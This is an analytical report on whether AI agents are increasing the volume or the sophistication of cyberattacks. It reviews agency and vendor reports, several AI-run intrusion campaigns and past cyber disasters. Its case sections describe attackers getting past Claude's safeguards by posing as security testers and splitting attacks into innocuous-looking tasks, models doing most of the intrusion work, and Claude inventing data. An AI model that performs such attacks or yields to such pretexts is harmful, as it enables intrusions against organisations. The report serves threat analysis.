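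Skill is also hard to judge from an account's activity. An expert who delegates everything to an agent may look much like a beginner who does the same, and such errors make real relationships look weaker. If random error made up 40% of the variance in both measures, a true correlation of 0.47 would appear as 0.28.

Anthropic's sample also excludes attackers who don't use its models. A skilled group has good reason to avoid an American company that can read its requests, and it can run an open-weight model on its own machines instead. The skilled users in the sample may therefore be unusually careless.

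Anthropic also found that removing skill from the score left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged. The skill component therefore has little effect on the score, but skill may still matter in attacks. The 54 users who moved through networks averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all users. Part of that difference may come from how the score is built, because Guru and colleagues say they give such techniques the highest risk weight.

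The observation that low-skilled users attempted live operations is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the correlation. It is evidence that agents reduce the skill needed to attempt such operations. The scores don't measure how often these users succeeded, and nothing in the study suggests that they could do anything experts couldn't.

### The "marked rise" in Britain

Software makers issued fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026, but attacks did not seem to increase as much. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts were still saying much the same in early November.

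On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The earlier statements could still have been right, because victims take time to notice and report incidents, and an increase that began in September would have been hard to see that month. AI-assisted attacks can also rise faster than attacks in general if criminals who used to work by hand switch to agents.

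The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model operate hacking tools. Security professionals wrote these frameworks to test their clients' defences. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named six of them and said Artex was attracting the most attention. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were using only familiar weaknesses, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

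*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the weaknesses included passwords and keys left in published code, default passwords, services with no password, and badly configured systems. The agents tried every entry point and credential they found, and used the error messages to adjust their next attempt. They could exploit a weakness within minutes of finding it.

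According to the same post, the frameworks provide "an uplift in capability", which seems to contradict the statement that they provide nothing new. Both can be true if the uplift is in thoroughness. Suppose a company has 1,000 entry points on the internet and one still has its default password. A person who has time to check 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it, while an agent that checks them all will find it. The agent is 20 times as likely to get in, using a technique that any beginner knows. In the SaferAI models' terms, this is efficacy uplift as well as volume uplift, but there is no sign of target uplift.

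It is less clear who the attackers were. In an earlier post quoted by The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, linked large-scale exploitation to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The November post instead emphasised cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Cheap tools let novices join in, but they also let existing criminals make more attempts. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so beginners do not account for all of the rise.

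These attacks generated a lot of traffic and touched nearly everything they found. This noise makes them easier to detect, although the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be built for stealth. Noise can also do harm, because an outage harms the victim even if the attacker never gets in. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports effects on victims that ranged from outages to compromised systems.

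### Security companies' reports

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), published in February, gives the most widely quoted figure for growth, an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025. CrowdStrike appears to have counted every attack by groups that used AI at some point, not only the attacks that used AI. For example, a chart of AI threats shows a 134% increase for the ransomware group Punk Spider, the same as the increase in all the group's intrusions, which rose to 198.

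AI may have helped these groups grow, but growth also makes a group's use of AI easier to discover. Suppose investigators have a 2% chance of finding traces of AI in any one intrusion. Their chance of finding at least one trace is then 33% for a group that carries out 20 intrusions and 98% for a group that carries out 200. Investigators are therefore more likely to class busy groups as AI-enabled, even if AI did not contribute to those groups' growth.

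In the same report, CrowdStrike judged that AI mainly improved established methods and had not created new kinds of attack. Some attackers had used agents with little supervision, but not on a large scale.

Attacks also became faster. On average, criminals took 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they compromised to another, down from 48 minutes in 2024. That gives defenders less time to react, even if the attack is technically ordinary. But the average has fallen every year since 2021, when it was 98 minutes, so AI agents can't have caused the whole trend.

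CrowdStrike's next report, from August 2026, is evidence against a surge in volume. SiliconANGLE reports that intrusions rose by about 4%, after a 27% rise the year before. CrowdStrike attributes the slowdown to attackers spending their time on fewer, more complex campaigns. Like-for-like growth may have been even lower, because the new count includes automated attacks that earlier editions left out. If these made up 4% of the new total, the older kinds of intrusion did not grow.

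This is the clearest sign in the companies' data of a move towards sophistication, but it has other possible explanations. CrowdStrike's report covers data from July 2025 to June 2026, which ends before the rise that the NCSC saw. Much of the data also comes from customers who pay for monitoring. The economic argument predicts the largest increase among small, neglected organisations, which are the least likely to be customers. Better defences could also force attackers to run complex campaigns, without any help from AI.

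By October, CrowdStrike was more worried about weaker attackers. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) describes the company's report on four groups that let agents make decisions and run commands. Two groups had built elaborate scaffolds, but the two with simple ones still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that difficult engineering was not the main barrier to larger campaigns, and it expected low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year.

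That is a considerable change from February, when the company thought that moderately resourced groups benefited most and that beginners' own mistakes held them back. Four groups are too few to show what is typical, but they do show that an attacker doesn't need to be good at building scaffolds to attack many organisations. A month later, according to Johnson, CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui told a conference that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly handed decisions to agents. Some of these groups used older open models with weak safeguards.

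Google's reports draw on attackers' observed use of its Gemini models and on investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a shift from early experiments with AI to its "industrial-scale application". In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google said its analysts had also identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believed was developed with the help of AI.

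The zero-day is evidence of greater sophistication, if sophistication means using a novel technique. But the attacker planned to use it in a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented by discovering the zero-day first. If the plan had worked, one advance in capability would have greatly increased the volume of attacks. The case doesn't show that AI extended what the most capable attackers can do, because people find and exploit zero-days without AI every year.

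Google's September report is mostly about speed and scale. Gizmodo quotes its finding that attackers had gone beyond simple prompts in the previous quarter and were using AI in several stages of an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the main example, in which attackers used a group of agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attackers had broken into an organisation's cloud systems before they set up the agents.

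SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of larger, better-resourced groups. This claim is narrower than the headline, which could suggest that small groups can now do what intelligence agencies do. A group that can quickly steal many ordinary passwords can't necessarily break into a well-defended ministry unnoticed. The states in the report mostly used AI for familiar jobs such as researching targets, translating messages and fixing malware, though one Chinese group was experimenting with an automated system for exploiting flaws and working inside networks.

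Google's September report and the NCSC's November post mainly describe faster and more numerous attacks. CrowdStrike's August report describes more complex campaigns but does not show that AI caused them. The October report and Anthropic's study describe weaker attackers who can do more than before. None of these increases required attacks beyond what skilled people could do without AI.

### What a steady 1.4% means

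The number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. The number exploited therefore also roughly doubled, from about 670 of the roughly 48,000 flaws published in 2025 to about 1,400 of the 100,000 that VulnCheck had counted in 2026 by mid-November. If the pace continues, the 2026 figure will be about 1,600 by the end of December. If AI had mostly found obscure flaws that were no use to attackers, the number exploited could have stayed at its 2025 level, and the share would then have fallen to about 0.7% by mid-November. The steady share suggests that the additional flaws are about as useful to attackers, on average, as the earlier ones.

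The final number could be higher, because attackers have had less time to exploit flaws published in the autumn. Some exploitation also goes unnoticed. But researchers who look harder for signs of exploitation will find more of them, which would make the increase look larger than it is.

Break-ins can rise more slowly than the number of exploited flaws, because an attacker with two ways into a company still breaks into only one company. Suppose a firm has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving any given exploited flaw open on its network. It has a 49% chance of having at least one open if attackers are exploiting 670 flaws, and a 75% chance if they are exploiting 1,400. The number of exploited flaws more than doubles, but the number of exposed firms rises by only about half. Attackers would also need enough time, or enough agents, to reach the newly exposed firms.

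This helps explain why exploited flaws increased without a matching rise in attacks before the autumn. It also means cheap agents and a larger supply of flaws reinforce each other, because more flaws expose more firms and cheap agents make it worthwhile to check them all.

However, vulnerability counts leave out much of what the NCSC saw. The catalogues list flaws in widely used products, so they do not normally include one company's misconfigured server or a password that an employee accidentally published. Agents could greatly increase the number of attacks that use such mistakes without any change in the count of exploited vulnerabilities.

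Counts of zero-days are a better but still inconclusive indicator of advanced attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) saw 42% more zero-days exploited before public disclosure in 2025 than in 2024. Google's count of 90 for 2025 was within the range of the previous four years. The two findings are compatible, since a 42% rise from 63 would give about 90, but the rise could then be ordinary fluctuation. CrowdStrike does not attribute the increase to AI, and surveillance vendors and states were exploiting zero-days long before agents could help them.

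### Why noisy attacks dominate the records

An attack enters the records only if somebody notices it, investigates it and passes the information on. Each source has its own blind spots:

| Record | How an attack gets into it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's banned accounts | A user's requests reveal malicious activity | Attackers who use other models or hide their purpose well |
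| Google's reports | Attackers misuse Gemini, or Mandiant investigates the break-in | Attackers on other models whose victims never call in investigators |
| CrowdStrike's reports | The company detects or investigates an intrusion | Organisations with little or no monitoring |
| NCSC's observations | Victims report incidents, or the agency learns of them itself | Intrusions that victims have not noticed or do not report |
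| Counts of exploited vulnerabilities | Someone finds evidence that attackers used a published flaw | Stolen passwords, misconfigured systems and unnoticed exploitation |

An intruder who logs in with one valid password during working hours looks like an employee, and is harder to spot than an agent that sets off alarms by trying thousands of passwords in an hour. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020, because attackers increasingly used real accounts and the victim's own software. Many similar intrusions presumably went undetected.

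A simple example shows how much this can distort a trend. Suppose there are 1,000 noisy attacks in a year, of which defenders detect 60%, and 100 quiet ones, of which they detect 5%. The records contain 600 noisy attacks and five quiet ones. The next year, noisy attacks rise by 10% and quiet ones triple:

| | Actual attacks, first year | Actual attacks, second year | Recorded, first year | Recorded, second year |
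|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 1,000 | 1,100 | 600 | 660 |
| Quiet | 100 | 300 | 5 | 15 |

Quiet attacks account for two thirds of the actual increase but only a seventh of the recorded one. An analyst who looked only at the recorded totals would conclude that attackers were mostly doing more of the same. The NCSC's November observations could undercount quiet attacks in the same way, so they are good evidence that noisy, ordinary attacks increased but poor evidence that quiet, advanced ones did not.

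Records of the past few months will be even more weighted towards noisy attacks than older records, because a noisy attack may be discovered the same day and a quiet one only years later. In June 2026, Google reported on a Chinese espionage campaign against North American research institutions that had been going on for several years. Investigators have had time to add late discoveries like this to the older records.

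Even when defenders find an intrusion, they may not realise that AI was involved. Defenders can recognise the publicly available frameworks by their behaviour, and an AI company can read the requests sent through its own service. A state agency that runs its own model and checks the output before using it might leave neither kind of evidence. Anthropic has some direct experience of this. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users were not always the most conspicuous or the most prolific, and often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they used.

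The records also undercount ordinary attacks, because a small firm may pay a ransom and tell nobody, and few victims report an attempt that failed. The mix of recorded attacks is therefore a poor guide to the real mix, particularly at the most advanced end, but this bias does not mean that the records exaggerate the volume of attacks.

Decoys avoid some of these problems. CrowdStrike posted login details for a monitored fake system in a public code repository, and watched an intruder use them to explore accounts and try to run an AI model. If researchers left the same kind of decoy in place for years, they could track indiscriminate attacks without relying on victims to notice or report them. They would learn much less about spies who want one company's secrets, because those spies have no reason to touch the decoy.

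## Reports on individual AI-run operations

Reports on single operations sometimes show what people and AI each did in an attack, which totals and trends rarely do. Investigators learn this by reading the attackers' requests to a model or finding a server the attackers left open. The most useful details are how skilled the operators were, how many targets they attacked at once, whether any technique was new, what people still did themselves, and how much harm resulted.

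### GTG-1002

In September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code for spying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a well-resourced group sponsored by the Chinese state. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven.

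The operators started each attack by specifying a target. They persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Their scaffold also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Copies of Claude then worked on several targets in parallel and kept notes, so an attack could pause and resume days later.

Anthropic estimates Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to keep. People also approved the use of stolen passwords to move further into a network. Anthropic believes the group later handed its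 access to other teams for longer-term spying.

Based on these figures, an operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour stretch of Claude's work could in principle supervise 25 intrusions at once. If each stretch took only an hour, the number would fall to seven.

The estimate for the whole campaign gives a similar picture. If the AI's work replaces work that people would otherwise have done, and people still do a share h of the total, then:

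**operations the same staff can run = previous number / h**

The group could run five times as many operations if people did 20% of the work, and ten times as many if they did 10%. Claude's mistakes increased the human share. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as new discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. If checking raised the human share from 10% to 20%, it halved the gain. By the same arithmetic, a more reliable model that needed people for only 5% of the work would allow 20 times as many operations.

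The group used almost no new technology. It relied on open-source scanners, password crackers and similar tools that professional security testers use, and most of the code it wrote connected these tools to Claude. Claude wrote a custom exploit for a flaw it found in one target's systems, but the flaw was of a well-known type.

The group stole account details and proprietary information, but the harm is hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't name the victims or estimate the damage. It also published no technical traces that outside investigators could use to check its claims.

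### Extra labour or a new capability?

The simplest reading is that the agents let an already capable group increase the volume of its attacks at low cost. The group had money, professional coordination and people who could build an agent framework, and it used familiar methods. Anthropic writes that the framework gave the group an "operational scale typically associated with nation-state campaigns", but the group was already state-sponsored and could presumably have attacked the same 30 organisations with more staff.

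The group's mix of techniques was comparable to that of dozens of medium-risk accounts in Anthropic's study, which also fits this reading. Guru and colleagues argue instead that the group stood out for its orchestration, meaning how it got an agent to chain many stages of an attack and decide what to do next. MITRE's catalogue had no entries for this, so a count of techniques would miss it.

Besides saving labour, AI orchestration could be fast enough to make some attacks succeed that would otherwise fail. Suppose stolen passwords work for only three hours before their owners change them. An agent that needs an hour to exploit each password can succeed, but a team that needs a day will fail however many it steals. Hiring more people might not speed the team up much, because they have to brief one another.

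GTG-1002's maximum risk score does not establish that agents made the group more capable, because a campaign in which the model does most of the work can score highly even if people could have done the same work. Better evidence would be a target that the group had failed to breach by hand and then breached with agents. Anthropic describes no such target, so the evidence better supports the view that agents gave this group more labour than new capability.

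The orchestration reading is stronger for small groups that could never assemble a team of experienced hackers. Anthropic warned that such groups could now potentially mount large attacks of this kind. In September 2025 they would first have had to build a scaffold like GTG-1002's, but less than a year later they could download one for free.

### Less skilled operators

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped decide what to steal, studied the victims' finances to set the demands and wrote the ransom notes. This resembles the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues had expected language models to make affordable.

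People did more of the work in this operation than in the GTG-1002 campaign. According to Anthropic, the intrusions began with compromised VPNs, which employees use to connect remotely, and a human remained closely involved in directing the operation. Anthropic also called the criminal sophisticated. The case is therefore better evidence that agents let one competent person work on the scale of a gang than that they make beginners competent.

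In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical skill had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The campaign lasted just over five weeks, an average of about 16 devices a day. The attackers looked for management pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the devices.

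The attackers moved deeper into some victims' networks and targeted backup systems, a common preparation for ransomware. They usually failed against well-maintained systems and moved on to easier victims. Of the early cases, this one comes closest to a pure increase in volume, because AI let the attackers work at a scale that would once have required a larger or more skilled group, but did not let them breach the organisations that such a group might have breached.

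The 600 devices are not directly comparable with GTG-1002's 30 targets, because a firewall is only a way into a network. A few intrusions into government agencies could easily matter more than hundreds of compromised firewalls at small companies.

### Artex

A Chinese security engineer developed Artex, an open-source scaffold for testing network security, and released it in July 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and agents choose and run the tools. Artex has no model of its own but works with most well-known ones. Attackers mostly chose the cheap Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed no observable safeguards when users described the work as security testing, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

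The developer removed Artex from GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 8 October after reports of abuse, but this did little to stop its spread. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

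Microsoft linked Artex to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group that compromised ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage their computers. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems. In several attacks, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. The number of successful sign-ins is not public, but the group reached some customers through identities belonging to ConnectWise's applications.

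This campaign combined a difficult step, compromising one supplier, with a lot of repetition. The compromise gave the attackers a possible route to thousands of organisations, and the agents could try to get into them faster than people could. The campaign is also a real example of attempts that may succeed or fail together, because they all relied on the same supplier.

CrowdStrike tied a second campaign to Vapor Panda, another China-based group. The attackers targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them, or about 4.5%. GTG-1002 seems to have had a higher success rate, though Anthropic may have counted lesser intrusions as successes. A spy agency can accept a rate of 4.5% if it wants intelligence from any of 200 ministries and companies, but not if it needs a particular ministry's secrets.

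Criminals also used Artex. An FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Greig also reports that Amazon found China-linked groups had stolen credentials for AI services and used them to run the models that searched for more credentials. Attackers who run models on stolen credentials have little reason to worry about the cost of failed attempts.

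In the same alert, the FBI says that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. RAND's tests make this plausible, but the best-described campaigns came from established groups. These campaigns show that skilled attackers wanted the extra labour, not how well a beginner would have done with the same tool.

### The European Commission breach

On 22 October, the European Commission noticed the first signs of an attack that disrupted its personnel systems for more than ten days. The attack affected payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation, among other services, according to Martin (2026) in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) says this was the first attack with an AI tool that the EU had reported.

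The AI contribution is fairly well established. A spokesperson confirmed that the attackers used AI tools but did not name any. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, had identified the link to Artex.

The Commission has not identified the attackers or their motive, and it knows of no ransom demand. Investigators found no evidence of a breach affecting staff in general, although the Commission notified some affected individuals. It also took several services offline as a precaution, so some of the disruption came from its response. That disruption still resulted from the attack, but it is weak evidence of how far the agents got.

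Without knowing how the attackers got in, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether they overcame good defences or found a forgotten password.

### The FBI's wider warning

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) called Artex one example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks. (A Trump administration order requires the agency to call AI "super intelligence".) The notice lists faster decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the immediate use of newly found passwords as signs of an AI agent.

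The notice does not count incidents or name victims. The Hacker News reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. CISA did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones. It said that the frameworks change the pace of attacks but not the techniques, and in the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents.

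The number of successful attacks may be growing quickly. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reported "explosive growth" during November. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, a cloud security company that sells protection against such attacks, so their claim would be more useful with a count and a description of how they recognised an agent.

People can also easily overstate AI's role. The FBI issued its first alert about Artex during a series of outages that affected Microsoft 365, American banks and air traffic. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the tool to the outages, and officials traced several of them to technical problems.

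### CyberStrikeAI and three servers

Attackers who left three servers open to the internet gave researchers an unusually direct comparison of different ways to use AI. TrendAI, the business security division of the company Trend Micro, found tools, target lists, logs and command histories on them. All three attackers had targeted organisations in Japan, and nothing suggests that they were connected. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how much each relied on AI:

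- **Agents did most of the work.** In October 2026, an operator used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source scaffold, to divide an attack among 44 agents. They tested for weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. The platform could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.
- **A person led with AI's help.** Over 24 days in August and September, another attacker used a language model to speed up planning and toolmaking. In one intrusion, the attacker entered a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land records, commercial records, passwords and emails.
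- **AI only helped write tools.** An experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October against VPN devices and other equipment at the edge of companies' networks, using published flaws and passwords found in configuration files.

There is less evidence of harm from the most automated attack than from the human-led one, which ended in a substantial theft. TrendAI describes agents checking weaknesses at the 19 organisations, but not stealing their data. Three cases can't establish a pattern, and the automated operation might have gone further if it had continued. But the number of agents is a poor guide to how dangerous an operation is. The 44 agents handled different parts of the same process, so they were not equivalent to 44 hackers attacking separately.

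TrendAI concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce but that the work was still "looking for unlocked doors". All three servers fit that description. Attackers had already used the same tool, CyberStrikeAI, against FortiGate devices in an earlier case.

Another intrusion shows why speed is an ambiguous sign of AI. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reconstructs a 16-day attack on four Amazon cloud accounts that included a burst of 56 commands in 141 milliseconds. That is far too fast for a model to have read each result before choosing the next command. The agent presumably launched a batch of prepared commands, as an ordinary script could. An agent's contribution is easier to see between such bursts, when it has to interpret the results and change its plan.

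### Zero-days and malware

The strongest challenge to the "unlocked doors" description is the zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026, which its analysts believed AI had helped to develop. To show that AI made the attacker more capable, investigators would have to establish that the attacker could not have found or bought the exploit without AI. Google's statement does not establish this, since AI could have "helped" by finding the flaw on its own or only by tidying up an expert's code. The controlled tests make it plausible that a model found the flaw on its own, because GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in current products, but that model came out months after Google's report.

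The evidence that AI took someone beyond their own abilities is stronger for malware. Anthropic's August 2025 report also described a seller who used Claude to build ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic, which could read the seller's requests, judged that the seller could not have written or repaired essential parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. That is a large gain for one person, but it did not produce a new kind of malware, since criminals could already buy ransomware from more competent programmers.

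Fancy Bear built a language model into its malware, an unusual design that made the group no more effective. A new way of using AI in an attack may therefore not let the attacker do anything new.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Operators | Scale | New technique? | What people did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | A competent criminal | At least 17 organisations | None reported | Directed the agent closely | Stolen data; some demands above $500,000 |
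| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Dependent on AI for essential parts | Sold to other criminals | No | Requested, packaged and sold the malware | Unclear |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | State-sponsored professionals | About 30 organisations | Only in its orchestration | Chose targets, approved main steps, checked results | A handful of intrusions |
| FortiGate, early 2026 | Limited skill | More than 600 devices | No | Ran the campaign with AI services | Access to devices and some networks |
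| Google's zero-day, 2026 | Not established | Wide-scale attack planned | Yes, a zero-day | Unclear | None known |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | State-aligned group | Sign-in attempts at over 2,250 customers | None reported | Chose targets, oversaw agents | Access to some customers' systems |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | Established China-based group | More than 200 organisations | None reported | Chose targets, oversaw agents | Malware at nine organisations |
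| South Korean finance, 2026 | Criminals of unknown skill | Several institutions | None reported | Unclear | Data on about 67,000 people |
| European Commission, 2026 | Unknown | One known victim | Unknown | Unknown | More than ten days of disruption |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, 2026 | Unknown | At least 19 organisations | None reported | Unclear | No confirmed theft |

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. In GTG-1002, an agent did most of the tactical work in a real spying campaign more than a year ago. The FortiGate attackers carried out hundreds of break-ins despite their limited skill. Neither case shows how common such operations are.

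The table is weak evidence that new techniques are rare. In seven of the operations that went ahead, investigators reported no new technique apart from orchestration. Even if these seven were a random sample of AI-run operations, as many as about 35% of all such operations could involve a new technique.

These reports are a biased sample, with biases in opposite directions. Security companies have commercial reasons to publicise anything new, so the shortage of new techniques in their reports is stronger evidence that such techniques are rare than it would be in a neutral list. But investigators learn most from attackers who make mistakes. TrendAI's three operators left their servers open, and GTG-1002 sent its requests to an American company that could read them. Attackers skilled enough to develop new techniques are probably less likely to make such mistakes.

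None of these reports follows the same attackers before and after they adopted agents, so an investigator can count the organisations a group attacked but has to guess how many it would have attacked without them. Microsoft and CrowdStrike track named groups over time, so they may be able to compare a group's targets, failures and speed from one year to the next. Breaches of ministries that a group had failed to break into for years would be much better evidence of greater sophistication than another campaign with thousands of login attempts.

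## What past cyber disasters show about attacker skill

As far as anyone knows, none of the AI-run operations that investigators have described in detail cost nearly as much as the worst cyberattacks on record. Those attacks show how much skill people have needed to cause billions of dollars of damage, and why the damage spread. Four of the best documented are:

| Attack | Attackers | Estimated loss | Source of the estimate |
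|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | The Russian military | More than $10 billion worldwide | The White House |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea, according to the US and British governments | More than $1 billion in the first four days | KnowBe4, a security company |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Criminals using the BlackCat ransomware | $3.09 billion in 2024 | UnitedHealth, the company's owner |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Hackers linked to a loose group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) | The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit |

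The estimates are only roughly comparable. UnitedHealth counted its own costs, while the Cyber Monitoring Centre tried to count losses across the British economy.

### Two worms and one leaked exploit

NotPetya began in June 2017 as an attack on Ukraine. The attackers used the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to distribute malware that destroyed data while posing as ransomware. It was a worm, so it kept spreading without anyone's help. According to Elgan (2024), it combined EternalBlue, an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), with Mimikatz, a tool that collects passwords from Windows machines. The passwords let it reach even computers whose owners had fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

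Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. But NotPetya also got into multinational companies and spread through their networks. The drug maker Merck reported losses of $870 million. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) cites the usual estimate of more than $10 billion in global losses, of which insurers have covered about $3 billion. The global total is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations reported an early count of only $1.2 billion in losses disclosed by companies, though that count was still rising.

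The attackers showed skill in getting into a supplier that many Ukrainian firms relied on and building a worm that spread in two ways. But the damage abroad is a poor measure of that skill. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" (Sobczak, 2018, *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia*), and a more careful attacker would probably have done less harm outside Ukraine.

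WannaCry had used the same exploit a month earlier. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The worm was cruder. It stopped if a particular web address answered, so a security researcher halted it on the first evening by registering the address. The NSA had found the flaw, which was the hardest part of the attack. Microsoft had released a fix two months before, and Britain's health department had received a warning about cyberattacks a year before.

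Nobody has a reliable figure for the total loss from WannaCry. Johnson (2017) reports KnowBe4's estimate for the first four days, and Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017) quotes a White House adviser saying the attack "cost billions". Estimates differ widely even for Britain's National Health Service. Digital Health's *Government puts cost of WannaCry to NHS at £92m* reports the government's figure of £92 million, including £73 million for IT work. Alford's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* describes an Imperial College London study that put the cost to hospitals at almost £6 million. That study looked at lost activity, including 13,500 cancelled outpatient appointments.

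### A clearing house and a carmaker

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. It is central to 15 billion transactions a year, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare attack expected to exceed USD 1 billion in costs*. In February 2024, it was broken into by a BlackCat affiliate, a criminal who uses the ransomware group's software and shares the proceeds. UnitedHealth's chief executive later told Congress that the intruder had used a stolen login for a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. The intruder then spent nine days in the network before encrypting it. That takes competence, but RAND's experts considered the entry route feasible even for amateurs.

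The damage grew because thousands of healthcare providers depended on one supplier and the recovery was slow, with some systems offline for months. UnitedHealth first expected costs of $1.6 billion, according to Healthcare Dive. The final total for 2024 included $2.2 billion for the response and $867 million for business disruption, according to *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* in Becker's Hospital Review. UnitedHealth also lent providers $9 billion to keep them operating. The reported ransom was $22 million, or 0.7% of UnitedHealth's costs, so the amount criminals hope to earn from an attack is a poor guide to the harm it will do.

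The attackers hit one company, Jaguar Land Rover, but more than 5,000 organisations lost money, many of them suppliers and dealers. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that the company's British factories stopped for five weeks and that it did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn* puts the cost of the halt at about £108 million a week. Five weeks at that rate comes to about £540 million, so most of the estimated £1.9 billion cost to the UK economy must come from the slow restart, the rebuilding of computer systems and losses at other firms.

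It is not clear how these attackers got in. teiss mentions employees being targeted, and members of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters have often relied on tricking staff, but that is too little evidence to judge how much skill this attack took.

### Skill and position

In three of the four cases, the damage depended heavily on what the attackers reached: hundreds of thousands of machines with the same flaw, a clearing house with few substitutes, or a manufacturer that supported thousands of other firms. NotPetya used both a widespread flaw and a well-chosen supplier.

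Two other incidents in Currat and colleagues' list show more clearly that damage need not match the attacker's skill. In 2020, spies inserted malicious code into an update of Orion, a network management product from the company SolarWinds, and got into thousands of organisations, including US government agencies. That was far harder than logging in with a stolen password. SolarWinds reported direct costs of at least $18 million, and insured losses elsewhere were about $90 million. In July 2024, without any attacker involved, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion.

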